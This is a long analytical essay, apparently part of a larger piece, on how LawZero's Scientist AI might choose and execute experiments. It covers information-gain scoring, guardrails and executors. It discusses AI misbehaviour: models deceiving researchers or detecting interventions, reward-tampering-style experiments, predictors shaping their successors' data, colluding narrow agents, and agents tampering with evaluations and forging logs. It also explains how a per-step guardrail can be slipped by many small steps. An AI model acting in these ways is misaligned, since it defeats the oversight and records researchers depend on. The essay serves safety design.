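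However, sampling experiments in strict proportion to their scores would produce too many weak ones. Suppose ten experiments would each yield 0.4 bits of information and 10,000 would each yield 0.01. The weak ones would have a total score of 100, compared with 4 for the good ones, so fewer than 4% of samples would be good. Raising every score to the fourth power before training would lift that share above 99.9%, but the samples would be less varied. Bengio and colleagues ask only that an experiment's probability increase with its information gain, which allows this adjustment.

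Training can also fall short of the theory. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* that proportional sampling is guaranteed only when training reaches the lowest possible loss everywhere, and that it is unclear how well these networks do with limited training. This matters less for choosing experiments than it might seem, because a scaffold could take a few hundred samples from an imperfect generator, calculate the information gain of each more carefully, and discard those the estimator had scored too high. But it could not recover good experiments that the generator never produced.

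Another risk is that an experiment could score well by tampering with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such "hacking" from the allowed experiments and have the system treat its own computations as outside the imagined world in which the experiment takes place.

### What exists and what is still on paper

GFlowNets are well established. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (2026) applies them to designing physics experiments, provides public code, and cites earlier uses in designing molecules, antimicrobial proteins and DNA sequences. Bengio and colleagues plan to draw on the substantial literature on neural networks that estimate mutual information, the quantity underlying expected information gain.

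The combination is still only a proposal. Bengio and colleagues describe in about a page what they would train, and they report no test of it. LawZero has not yet reported a trained Predictor to supply the probabilities, but researchers could try the procedure with an ordinary language model instead. An obvious comparison would be to ask the same model for a few hundred experiments in plain words and score those, since this needs no generator.

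### Systems that invent hypotheses and then pick experiments

In two systems from 2026, a language model writes new hypotheses as results come in, and a separate procedure searches for the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to produce many candidate explanations and a larger one to condense them into a main hypothesis, some rivals and a region of the experimental space worth searching. Within that region, the system picks the experiment where the candidates' predictions differ most, then fits every candidate to the enlarged dataset. It checks whether the leading candidate is stable by refitting it to random resamples of the data. If the fits agree, the system switches to experiments that refine that hypothesis instead of testing it against others.

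The researchers tested this on simulated systems with a limited number of measurements, mainly using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The task in NewtonBench is to find laws of physics that its designers have altered so that a model cannot recite them from memory. The other two tasks are to work out how the speed of an enzyme reaction depends on its conditions, and to work out which genes switch others on or off.

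| Test | What counts as success | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | Correct form of the law | 67.6% | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | Correct form of the law | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Gene networks | Entire network correct | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

The strongest alternatives needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many measurements to match these results. Removing the step that chooses experiments by disagreement substantially reduced performance on all three tests.

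The enzyme result is the most relevant here because the best competing method was Bayesian experimental design with a predefined class of models. It solved 77.8% of the easy reactions, compared with 55.6% for LLM-AutoSciLab, but none of the hard ones, of which LLM-AutoSciLab solved 42.9%. Kabra and colleagues take this as a sign that the true law was often missing from the predefined class. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they apparently tested the Bayesian method on only three hard reactions. The published averages add up only if they scored it on 38 reactions, three of them hard, and LLM-AutoSciLab on all 57.

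*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) reports a cleaner test on the same 57 reactions. Its system, MDA, gives the language model the smaller role of only suggesting laws. MDA starts with nine textbook laws and up to twelve from the language model, fits them all numerically, and weights each by how well it explains the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. If the best law still fits badly, MDA shows the language model where the current laws go wrong and asks for six more.

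Numerical code chooses the experiments. For each candidate experiment *e*, it calculates

*V*(*e*) = Σ *P*(*m*) (*μ*ₘ(*e*) − *μ*(*e*))²,

where *P*(*m*) is the weight of law *m*, *μ*ₘ(*e*) is the result that law predicts, and *μ*(*e*) is the weighted average of all the predictions. This score is a substitute for expected information gain. Murphy also gives the average log ratio that Bengio and colleagues would use to train their estimator, but found it too slow and noisy for searching over experiments. The substitute is fast, though it ignores the fact that measurements are noisier in some conditions than in others.

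MDA passed a run if its predictions for new conditions were accurate enough. It passed 74.9% of runs after 20 measurements and 78.4% after 25. LLM-AutoSciLab, which Murphy ran with the same language model, passed 15.8% after both 20 and 25. Some of that gap may come from the setup, because Murphy added noise to the measurements and allowed LLM-AutoSciLab only one formula search, at the end of each run.

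Murphy's comparisons of MDA with altered versions of itself avoid this problem. After 15 measurements, the full system had a pass rate 33 points higher than a version limited to the nine textbook laws. The whole gain came from the 48 reactions that follow some other law, since both versions passed every time on the remaining nine. In a subset of twelve reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement cut the prediction error by 69% or 87% compared with random experiments, depending on how the system fitted the laws.

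Adding hypotheses during the work helps when the true one is missing at the start, at least for equations. But MDA adds new laws only when the best existing one fits badly. It would not have caught the earlier case in which removing a direction damaged the whole model, because the wrong explanation predicted those results well.

Murphy also gave the measurements to a language model and had it predict new results without any explicit laws. The model did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those MDA had chosen. An experiment that separates written hypotheses is therefore not always the best one for improving a predictor that learns from examples, so a team using Scientist AI might want both kinds of experiment.

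### Choosing an experiment and inventing one

Both systems choose from options that people defined beforehand, and neither invents a new kind of experiment. For the reactions, both set the same seven quantities, such as concentration, temperature and acidity. In the gene task, LLM-AutoSciLab raises or lowers the activity of particular genes. Murphy also tested MDA on simulated diabetes patients and nerve cells, where it chose from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses for the patients and 90 patterns of electric current for the cells.

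*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that this is true of the field in general. Ross King helped build Adam, a robot that chose and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes. King writes that people still largely determine which instruments today's systems use and which actions they may take, and that these systems "rarely invent new experimental technologies". On King's 0-to-5 scale of scientific autonomy, a system at level 3 chooses and runs experiments within a space that people have defined, while one at level 5 can create new experimental methods. To reach level 5, King writes, a system would have to invent new experimental actions, recognize when an instrument is inadequate, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment.

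A search through the 12 million interpretability tests can only find experiments that their descriptions can express. Suppose the three ways of disturbing a layer are to erase its values, scale them or add noise. The search will never find activation patching, because patching copies values from a second prompt and the descriptions have no place for one. A researcher has to invent that addition, and then a generator can explore thousands of patching experiments that nobody has listed.

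This limitation matters a great deal in alignment, where progress often comes from finding a new way to measure something. Researchers have plenty of hypotheses about whether a model is deceptive, but they lack a measurement that would give a different result if it were. A generator that only recombines existing tests could produce many informative variations and still miss the experiment the field needs.

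King's objection is somewhat weaker for AI research than for chemistry, because a new experiment on a neural network usually requires new code but no new equipment. Bengio and colleagues say only that the estimator takes an experiment's "specification" as input. If that specification were a program, it could express activation patching or a method nobody has thought of. Finding such a program would be hard, because almost every random program crashes or measures nothing, so a generator that started from scratch would get hardly any useful scores to learn from. It would have to begin with a language model that already writes working experiments, and would probably inherit that model's bias toward familiar ones.

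Scoring is also harder for new methods. The predictor has to estimate what an instrument will show before anyone has used it, when the predictor has the least data. A model under study might also try to deceive the scientist, whereas King counts it as an advantage of science that nature does not. If the model can detect that someone is disturbing its activations, as the models in LawZero's study could, the predictor also has to account for the test changing the model's behavior.

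Even a perfect estimator would undervalue many new instruments if it scored one experiment at a time. Like the uncalibrated lie probe described earlier, most new instruments give first readings that mean little until someone has checked them against known cases. A GFlowNet could in principle avoid this problem, because it builds each item in steps and scores only the finished item. The specification would have to let a single item contain both the calibration and the experiment that uses it.

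## Does choosing experiments turn a predictor into an agent?

A system that ranks experiments by expected information gain favors some actions over others because of their predicted effects, which is close to having a goal. The intended effect is only that researchers know more, but a system with a strong preference for knowing more might also prefer more computing power, fewer interruptions and access to data that people want to keep private. LawZero is trying to build a predictor without such preferences.

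Expected information gain partly meets LawZero's definition of goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. Experiment A, which removes an internal direction to see whether an unwanted behavior disappears, scores 0.397 bits. It would score the same if "disappears" and "persists" were swapped throughout the calculation, so the score doesn't favor either result. But it favors running A over running B, along with everything that running A involves, such as using 50 GPU-hours and damaging a copy of the model. A company that automatically ran the top-scoring experiment would have built something with a narrow preference.

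### Where the preference sits in LawZero's designs

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented experimental design as a strength of Scientist AI. They argued that a system could design experiments from predicted probabilities alone, so science would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. A neural network called the experiment generator would learn to propose informative experiments for people to carry out.

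In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues seemed to take this back. In a footnote about averaging over two rival theories, they write that Scientist AI has no drive to settle the matter by intervening in the world, and "no channel through which a user could instill one".

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues responded to the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes. They separate the part that acts from the Predictor, which has to stay honest. Scaffold code can gather information under explicit criteria that people audit, or people can gather it themselves, as long as the Predictor's training does not depend on the consequences.

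The three positions are easier to compare by asking which component would hold the information-gain objective.

| Where the objective sits | Who proposes or allows it | What people could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor's own training | Nobody, because consequence invariance forbids it | The training code, but not the preference the Predictor learned |
| A separate neural network | Bengio and colleagues in 2025 | The reward formula, but not everything the network learned from it |
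| Scaffold code | Bengio and colleagues in 2026, if the criteria are explicit and audited | The formula and every score |
| The researchers | Fornasiere and colleagues, by implication | The researchers' stated reasons |

Both positions hold that the Predictor itself should have no preference for information, which is the most important point. If the footnote is only about the Predictor, the two positions are compatible and the 2025 generator is an optional extra. But the claim that no channel exists is too strong. A few dozen lines of scaffold code could query the Predictor for the probabilities in the formula and pick the experiment with the highest score. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that scaffolding can easily make a text-predicting language model goal-directed.

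The 2025 generator is harder to reconcile with the July paper. Bengio and colleagues want any agency to be in code that people can read, not in a neural network's weights. They also say that success for any learned component that selects tool calls should mean improving the Predictor's training objective. That objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior for the data it already has. Most experiments instead add data, which changes the posterior.

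Many machine learning experiments are a borderline case. If the code, data and random seed are known, the result of a training run already follows from them, and running it only reveals what the Predictor lacked the computing power to work out. The July rule might therefore allow a learned component to choose such runs, though the paper does not discuss this.

One way to combine the designs would be to treat the experiment generator like the Explainer, as an untrusted source of suggestions. The scaffold would recalculate every score with the written formula, so a biased generator could still leave out good experiments but could not make a bad one look good.

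### Two rounds of experiment and retraining

The main protection for the Predictor is the rule that each training run uses a dataset fixed beforehand, so the results of experiments can't enter the run in progress. People may add them, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a later run.

Suppose a team trains a first Predictor and freezes its weights. It gives each explanation of the unwanted behavior a probability of 0.5. The scaffold gets the probabilities it needs from the Predictor, experiment A scores highest, and a researcher runs it. The behavior disappears. When the scaffold includes this result in the context of its next query, the Predictor's probability for the single-direction explanation rises to 0.82. Without the result in the context, it would still be 0.5, because the Predictor's weights have not changed and it keeps no memory between queries.

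For the second round, the team adds the log of experiment A to the dataset and trains a second Predictor, which answers 0.82 without a reminder. If the behavior had persisted, training would have pushed the second Predictor toward 0.11 instead. Training does not reward either Predictor for making A look attractive or for how A turned out. This is why Bengio and colleagues say that the training signal does not reward attempts to manipulate how future data is collected.

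Using the first Predictor to choose experiments need not bias the second. If the choice depends only on data already in the record, the probability of choosing experiment A is the same under both explanations, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and only A's result matters. Bengio and colleagues also use separate variables for which observation someone selected and what that observation showed.

This works only if the record is complete. Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if a dataset causes deception and 0.3 if it doesn't, and both possibilities start out equally likely. The team runs the test ten times and gets three positives, which is what a harmless dataset would produce on average. With all ten results, the probability that the dataset causes deception falls to about 0.00003. If the scaffold saves only the positives, and the second Predictor treats them as the whole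 record, the probability rises to 0.96 instead.

### Selection from one round to the next

The fixed-dataset rule applies to one training run at a time. Between runs, a laboratory chooses the network's architecture, the method of contextualization, the scaffold and the guardrail's threshold. If its managers keep the choices that led to the most useful experiments, they are selecting by consequences, even though no single run breaks the rule.

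Such selection adds little risk if dangerous Predictors are as rare as LawZero hopes. Keeping the better of two versions can at most double the chance of ending up with a dangerous one. Ten such choices in a row, each building on the last, can raise it about a thousandfold. In an example about a mental-health chatbot, Bengio and colleagues suppose that a dangerous Predictor would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which would still be negligible after a thousandfold increase.

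They call the figure illustrative, and its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. One change to the contextualization could make a Predictor underestimate the harm of every experiment in a field. A shared error like this is far more likely than 10,000 separate ones. It would also make the guardrail block fewer experiments, so the laboratory would look more productive and might keep the change.

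Feedback can also return through the data. The July paper assumes that nobody selects the data to make the Predictor cause a particular effect once people use it. Bengio and colleagues think this would be hard and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attempts out of their analysis. The assumption is reasonable for a dataset gathered from many independent sources, but less so when part of the system decides which data to collect. For example, a coding agent that knew a model lied about medicine but not about products could propose only product tests. Contextualization would not help, because every record would be true.

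A Predictor could influence its successor through the experiments its answers led people to run. A single run gives it no incentive to do this, but Bengio and colleagues prove their guarantee for one Predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. A laboratory could reduce these risks by deciding in advance how it will choose between versions of the Predictor and by logging every proposed experiment, including the rejected ones. It could also pick some experiments at random, so that the Predictor's answers don't shape all the new data.

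### Tampering with the source of information

The tampering that Bengio and colleagues want to rule out resembles reward tampering, in which an AI gains control of the mechanism that rewards it. They give no worked example, but it's easy to construct one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's model will deceive customers next month, which is one bit of uncertainty. Someone proposes an experiment that fine-tunes the model to lie. This would remove the uncertainty, so a scaffold that compared uncertainty before and after would credit the experiment with a full bit of information, even though the fine-tuning only caused the deception. Information gain can also be calculated from uncertainty about the experiment's outcome, but the two forms of the formula agree only if the experiment doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. Here the outcome-based form gives zero, because the model's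 behavior is already certain once the fine-tuning is assumed. Calculating both forms would expose the problem. The scaffold could also be limited to questions about facts settled before the experiment begins, such as what the current model has already learned.

Other experiments would produce genuine information by unacceptable means. Breaking into a competitor's servers might be the most informative way to find out what data its model was trained on. The calculation favoring the break-in would be correct, so only a separate check for harm could stop it. A system might also alter its own code or records to make its answers more certain.

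Bengio and colleagues exclude such "hacking" and place the system's own computations outside the imagined world. They also rely on the guardrail, which would reject a proposed experiment that was likely to be harmful under any sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rules.

The exclusion depends on someone defining hacking, and the same paper argues that rules for acceptable behavior almost always have loopholes. Considering several readings of a rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Treating the system's computations as outside the world is also awkward in alignment research, where the system under study may be Scientist AI itself. For example, to predict whether an attack would fool the guardrail, the Predictor has to include the guardrail in the world it models.

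The guardrail also evaluates one proposal at a time. In the July version, it compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm) with and without the proposed step. Suppose the baseline risk is 1%, the threshold is a log-odds increase of 0.2, and each of twenty experiments would add 0.1. The guardrail would approve them all, since each alone raises the risk only to 1.1%. If the increases add up, the series raises it to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest giving a series a fixed risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

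### Would agents learn faster?

Even a predictor that avoids all this may perform worse than systems that don't try to. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AIs limited to giving information will be worse than agents at both learning and acting. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to try next. A clinical trial that analyzes its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the planned sample. Adapting an experiment to its early results can improve it by 50% or more compared with dividing the measurements evenly. Branwen also argues that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act.

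Branwen also argues that the economic pressure to remove a person from decisions grows as everything else gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. In alignment research, this pressure would depend greatly on how long each experiment runs. If a person needs ten minutes to approve each one, approval takes up 98% of the total time for a ten-second activation-patching test, but only 0.2% for a three-day training run.

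AI systems that run experiments without a person at each step are already in use. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI scientists that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and repeat the cycle. Rowstron and Chadha work at ARIA, a British research funding agency that has begun experimenting with AI in science.

Several causal explanations can fit the same observations, and often only an intervention can tell them apart. This leads to a stronger objection from causal inference, that a system that never acts can't do the most important part of science. However, a fixed dataset can include records of interventions people have already made, and the order of events also rules out some explanations. Bengio and colleagues still need new experiments, because their argument for accuracy requires the data to become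 increasingly informative about how the world works, and the Predictor doesn't collect such data itself.

The claim that agents learn better has good replies. In Branwen's statistical examples, choosing the data improves learning, and a written formula can choose it. In Murphy's tests, ordinary numerical code chose the data and did far better than random choice. Branwen also counts it as an action when a neural network selects which parts of its input to process. The Predictor could do this too, because LawZero forbids only training it on the consequences of its answers.

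Still, the code in Murphy's tests chose from a range of conditions people had defined. Agents may have a much larger advantage in open-ended work, such as writing and debugging a new experiment or noticing an odd result and following it up. A predictor might also need more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, and critics of Scientist AI worry that the heavier training would make unintended goals more likely. Bengio and colleagues expect the opposite, because more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the correct posterior, but neither side has measured the effect.

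Branwen is probably right that agents will displace tools in most research, where people can check the results and speed matters. The argument is weaker for alignment research because it is about how well the two kinds of system perform, not how far people can trust them. If researchers suspect that an agent has a stake in the answer, they may well accept a slower tool that doesn't.

### The predictor, the code and the people as one system

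A predictor that isn't an agent can still be part of one. In a loop of experiments, the Predictor supplies the intelligence and the executor supplies the ability to act. The goal comes from the scaffold or the researchers, and the growing dataset serves as memory. The loop as a whole is an agent to some degree by LawZero's definition. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking a predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. An experiment loop has much the same structure, with knowledge as the goal.

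LawZero accepts that the overall system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Bengio and colleagues do not extend their guarantees to such a system, and they leave safety arguments for agentic scaffolds to future work. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more consistent with agency than people have appreciated.

The distinction between a predictor and an agent matters because the two arrive at their answers differently. Some critics conclude that it means little, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the top-rated move, with no change inside the program. One way to tell a predictor from an agent is to check whether its answer would change if people planned to use it differently. An honest predictor gives a 0.9 chance that removing the direction will stop the behavior, whether a high number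 would lead the team to run the experiment or to cancel it. An agent whose goal was to have the experiment run would adjust the number. This test is harder to apply when the prediction itself affects the result.

If the goal is in the scaffold, people can read it, change it and stop the loop without retraining anything. But the goal may still be a bad one. Given the goal "Run the most informative experiment", a powerful predictor searching a large enough space could find a harmful experiment that nobody had foreseen. LawZero's theorem would not prevent this, because the Predictor's answers could all be accurate.

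The whole system is more agentic the further ahead it plans, the sooner it gets results and the more it can do without asking. At one end, a scaffold ranks twenty experiments one step ahead, and a researcher runs one and returns with the result a week later. At the other, a network trained to plan a whole series, as in Deep Adaptive Design, starts each experiment itself within milliseconds of the last result. Both could use the same Predictor. The faster arrangement may be acceptable for patching tests on a small model in an isolated environment, since Bengio and colleagues think that agents with narrow abilities and few available actions might be safe to operate. It is harder to justify for training large models, where waiting for a person's approval barely lengthens the experiment.

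## Who or what carries out the experiments?

One person or machine can choose an experiment and another can run it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated laboratories, gives two examples. A pipetting robot that follows a script runs experiments a person has chosen, whereas an optimization program can choose every experiment and have a technician run them. A predictor combined with a scaffold is like the optimization program. It can choose experiments, but it needs an executor, meaning the person, program or machine that carries out the experiment and records its result.

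### The work between a plan and a result

The sales-data test compares a model fine-tuned on sales conversations with one fine-tuned on neutral ones. Most of the jobs in the test have a routine part and a part that takes judgment.

| Job | Routine part | Part that takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Calling standard libraries for training and sampling | Turning "ask medical questions" into particular prompts and a rule for grading the answers |
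| Preparing data | Converting formats, removing duplicates | Deciding which neutral conversations make a fair comparison |
| Launching and watching runs | Starting jobs, restarting them after a hardware fault | Deciding whether an odd loss curve is a reason to stop |
| Telling a bug from a negative result | Repeating standard checks | Thinking of what could have gone wrong and how to test for it |
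| Logging | Saving code, settings and outputs | Very little, once someone has decided what to save |

Telling a bug from a negative result is the most open-ended of these jobs. Experiment A removes an internal direction to test whether an unwanted behavior depends on it. If the behavior persists, the probability that it depends on the direction falls from 0.5 to 0.11. But suppose there is a 15% chance that the code removes nothing, perhaps because it edits a copy of the activations that the network never uses. Then, if the behavior persists, the probability falls only to 0.22, and the chance that the code has this bug rises to 28%.

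The possibility of a bug also lowers experiment A's expected information gain from 0.397 to 0.275 bits. A predictor that ranks experiments therefore has to account for how often the executor makes mistakes. Researchers can check for a bug with a positive control, which applies the same code to a case where they already know the intervention works.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a researcher requests, those that actually occur and those an instrument measures. In a training run, these might be the learning rate in the configuration file, the one the program used and the one in the log. They also warn that data can go missing for reasons related to the outcome. For example, training might crash most often on the datasets that change a model most. A team that analyzed only the finished runs would then underestimate the effect of such datasets.

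### People working from a written specification

In the simplest arrangement, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, people run the experiments the system proposes. The scaffold produces a specification, and a researcher writes the code, runs it and returns the results. A person who can ask what the experiment is for makes every judgment in the table.

The drawback is speed. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher 10 hours: 2 for design, 5 for coding, 2 for watching runs and 1 for analysis. If a perfect predictor and its scaffold take over all the design and analysis, 7 hours remain, and the researcher can do about 1.4 times as many experiments. Handing only the coding to a good programmer would save 5 hours rather than 3. If the design, analysis and coding are all handed off, only 2 hours remain, and the researcher can do 5 times as many experiments.

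How informative the experiments are also matters, not just the hours spent. If the predictor's experiments were twice as informative as the ones researchers would have picked, the first arrangement would yield about 2.9 times as much information per hour, even with people writing all the code.

This arrangement fails when the specification is incomplete. A scaffold might omit something a researcher would take for granted, such as keeping the test questions out of the training data. The executor then has to guess, and may run a different experiment from the one the predictor scored. A test for deception may be especially sensitive to how the implementer words the questions and grades the answers, even if changing the implementer rarely alters the result of an ordinary machine learning experiment.

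Debugging is also harder for people who didn't design the experiment, because they have a weaker sense of which results should surprise them. They may need to work out why the scaffold selected that experiment, which takes up some of the time the predictor saved on design.

### Tools that run one kind of experiment

Narrow tools already run many machine learning experiments without a person at each step. A person gives a hyperparameter optimizer a range for each training setting, such as the learning rate. The optimizer then trains a model with one combination of settings, records its score and picks the next combination. An evaluation suite runs a fixed set of tests on any model it can load.

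Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a program from 2023, automated one kind of interpretability experiment. It worked backward from a network's output and tested the connections one at a time by activation patching. If patching a connection changed the output by less than a set amount, ACDC removed it. The remaining connections were a candidate for the circuit, the part of the network that produces the behavior being studied. Later tools use gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once, which is faster but less exact. Researchers still had to supply the prompts, the contrasting prompts to patch from and the measure of change.

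Adam, the robot that King helped build, shows that a narrow tool can run a full cycle of experimental research. It stored background knowledge about yeast and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It selected growth experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery and relied more on efficient search than on explicit hypotheses.

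Adam completed the whole cycle with no general-purpose agent, which is encouraging for LawZero's approach. Bengio and colleagues give a drug-discovery robot as an example of the narrow agents they think might be safe to operate, but also warn that narrow AIs could collude. Collusion is hardly a concern with a hyperparameter optimizer, but it would be with several capable coding models that each did one job.

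A narrow tool can't help with experiments outside the class it was built for. For example, an evaluation suite can count a model's false answers about medicine, but if the researcher then wants to know whether the model lies only when it expects nobody to check, someone has to build a new test. Alignment researchers will reach this limit often because they regularly need new kinds of measurement.

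Narrow tools are also poor at debugging. If a data-loading fault ruins a training run, a hyperparameter optimizer records a bad score and may avoid similar settings from then on. Xu and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower a single score, so researchers can't tell from the score which part needs fixing.

A tool can run a wider range of experiments if an AI agent can edit part of it. *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* describes autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. One file fixes the data and constants, and another contains instructions written by a person. The agent edits only a third file, the training program. Each experiment lasts five minutes, so the agent runs about twelve an hour. It keeps or discards each change based on a single number, which measures how well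 the resulting model predicts text it wasn't trained on.

This works because the score is a good measure of what Karpathy wanted. Few alignment questions have such a score. If the score were the share of false answers, for instance, an agent could improve it by producing a model that refused to answer anything.

### Generated code checked by a predictor

A third arrangement would have an untrusted generator write a program from a specification supplied by the scaffold. The scaffold then asks the Predictor how likely the program is to meet the specification and how likely it is to cause harm. Fornasiere and colleagues list "Will executing this source code pose a security risk?" among their sample questions. If the first probability is high enough and the second low enough, the scaffold runs the program in an isolated environment with no network connection and saves the output. *AI Safety*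 outlines a similar process for a software patch, in which an agentic scaffold proposes the patch, the Predictor forecasts its consequences, and independent verification and operational controls provide further checks.

Experiments with ordinary language models show which parts of this arrangement are hard. *Curie* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent plans experiments and others write and run the code. Before running a program, the system checks that it matches the plan and contains no placeholders or hard-coded values. It then runs the program several times in a clean environment.

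The researchers tested Curie five times on each of 46 computer science questions with known answers. They compared it with OpenHands, a coding agent, and Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. All three used GPT-4o.

| System | Sound design | Code ran with consistent results | Code matched the plan | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 97.9% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 36.1% |
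| Curie, questions about training models | 95.2% | 66.7% | 39.3% | 41.7% |
| OpenHands | 83.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% | 10.5% |
| Magentic-One | 82.9% | 6.8% | 35.2% | 2.3% |

Design was the easiest step for all three systems, and it is the step where a predictor would help most. Kon and colleagues point out that the designs were fairly simple, and today's models write much better code than GPT-4o did. Still, these systems so often failed to get from a sound design to a correct conclusion that better designs alone would have helped them little.

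Checking the code against the plan would not have been enough either. Judging from the averages, the code matched the plan but the conclusion was wrong in at least 37% of Curie's attempts. On the questions about training models, correct conclusions were slightly more common than matching code, so some correct conclusions apparently came from code that didn't follow the plan.

Kon and colleagues used a language model to grade most of the work, but they compared code with plans by hand because mismatches in meaning are hard to detect. The Predictor would have to make this comparison. Suppose it accepted 95% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones. If 73% of the generator's programs were correct, about 7% of the accepted ones would still be faulty. If only 39% were correct, about 25% of the accepted ones would be faulty. If a researcher spent an hour and a half reading each program to catch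 the remaining faulty ones, the speed-up in the earlier example would fall from 5 to 2.9.

Proofs could replace some of these estimates. *MAGS* (2026) translates generated programs into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and tries to prove that they meet a safety definition. It freezes the definition first, so that the agents writing the proofs can't weaken it, and tests the definition on three safe programs, which must pass, and three unsafe ones, which must fail. A laboratory could similarly test the Predictor by giving it experiment code with planted bugs.

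*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that AI agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can create correct software. It proposes accepting a result only if it comes with a certificate that a separate, verified program can check. Errors are then more likely to be in the specification than in the proof. For the sales-data test, a proof could establish that both copies receive the same number of training steps and that every answer reaches the log, but not that the questions measure deception.

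*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the problem becomes solvable in principle but remains intractable. The paper also shows that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The Predictor can still give useful probabilities, but the scaffold should isolate every program it runs, including those the Predictor rates as safe.

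Debugging causes more trouble in practice. The first version of the code often fails, so the generator has to see the error, revise the program and try again. After twenty rounds, it is working much like a coding agent, even if the Predictor approves every step. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a faulty program will pass an imperfect check. If the Predictor accepts 20% of faulty programs, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is about 67%. The scaffold should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep the rejected versions for people to inspect.

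Using the Predictor to check an untrusted generator is safer for arguments than for programs, because a bad argument does no harm until someone believes it, while a program has effects as soon as it runs. A generator has a clear advantage over narrow tools because it can write code for an experiment nobody has run before. But such code is the hardest for the Predictor to check, because its training data contains few similar examples.

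### Keeping the record accurate

An executor that gets a result wrong can also damage later Predictors. The logs of executed code count as facts in Scientist AI's dataset, and the design's mathematics assumes that every recorded fact is true. The next Predictor would therefore learn from a false log as if it were accurate. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend data-quality checks and greater caution in safety-critical uses, but don't specify how to confirm that a log is genuine.

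Dishonest executors are a practical concern because in 2026 AI agents tampered with evaluations they were part of. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation of one such incident that August. But a broken script that writes "passed" after every run would do the same damage.

Three positive results from experiment A raise the probability of the single-direction explanation to 0.989 if the logs are accurate. If there is a 10% chance that an executor reports a positive result whatever happens, the probability reaches only 0.88 when the same executor does all three runs, and 0.97 when three independent executors do one each. If the first executor continues and reports ten positives in a row, the probability falls to about 0.81. Even a real effect would probably have failed to appear at least once in ten runs, so the unbroken series makes it more likely that the executor always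 reports a positive.

Recording fewer claims as fact in the dataset can limit the damage from honest mistakes. Suppose a grading program prints 31% because it counts refusals as lies. It is true that the program printed 31%, but false that the model lied in 31% of its answers. If the dataset records only the first statement as fact, the Predictor can still work out that the program is faulty. When the scaffold can't verify a log at all, it could record the log as a claim by the executor, so that the Predictor learns how reliable that source is.

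Forged logs require different defenses. The scaffold should write the record instead of the experiment's own code, and nobody should be able to alter an entry afterward. In Curie, which has a version of this safeguard, the agents that run experiments can add results to their own part of the record but can't change unrelated parts, and the system checks each entry before saving it. This protects the record but can't show that the experiment was sound. Repeating the experiment can, though different kinds of repetition catch different problems.

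| Repeat | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same code and random seed, on another machine | A forged or damaged log | A bug in the code |
| Same code, new random seeds | A result due to chance | A bug in the code |
| New code written from the same specification | A bug in the original code | A flaw in the specification |

The third kind is the most valuable and takes the most work. It is less independent than it looks if the same language model writes both programs, since the model may make the same mistake in both.

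A laboratory doesn't have to repeat every experiment. If it reruns a random 10%, it has an 88% chance of catching an executor that has falsified twenty logs, but only a 10% chance of catching one that has falsified a single log. It should therefore independently rerun any experiment whose result would change an important decision. Rerunning activation patching takes very little compute. Repeating a three-day training run doubles the computing bill, so a team might save copies of the model during training and repeat only a randomly chosen stretch between two of them.

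## How well do models predict the results of machine-learning experiments?

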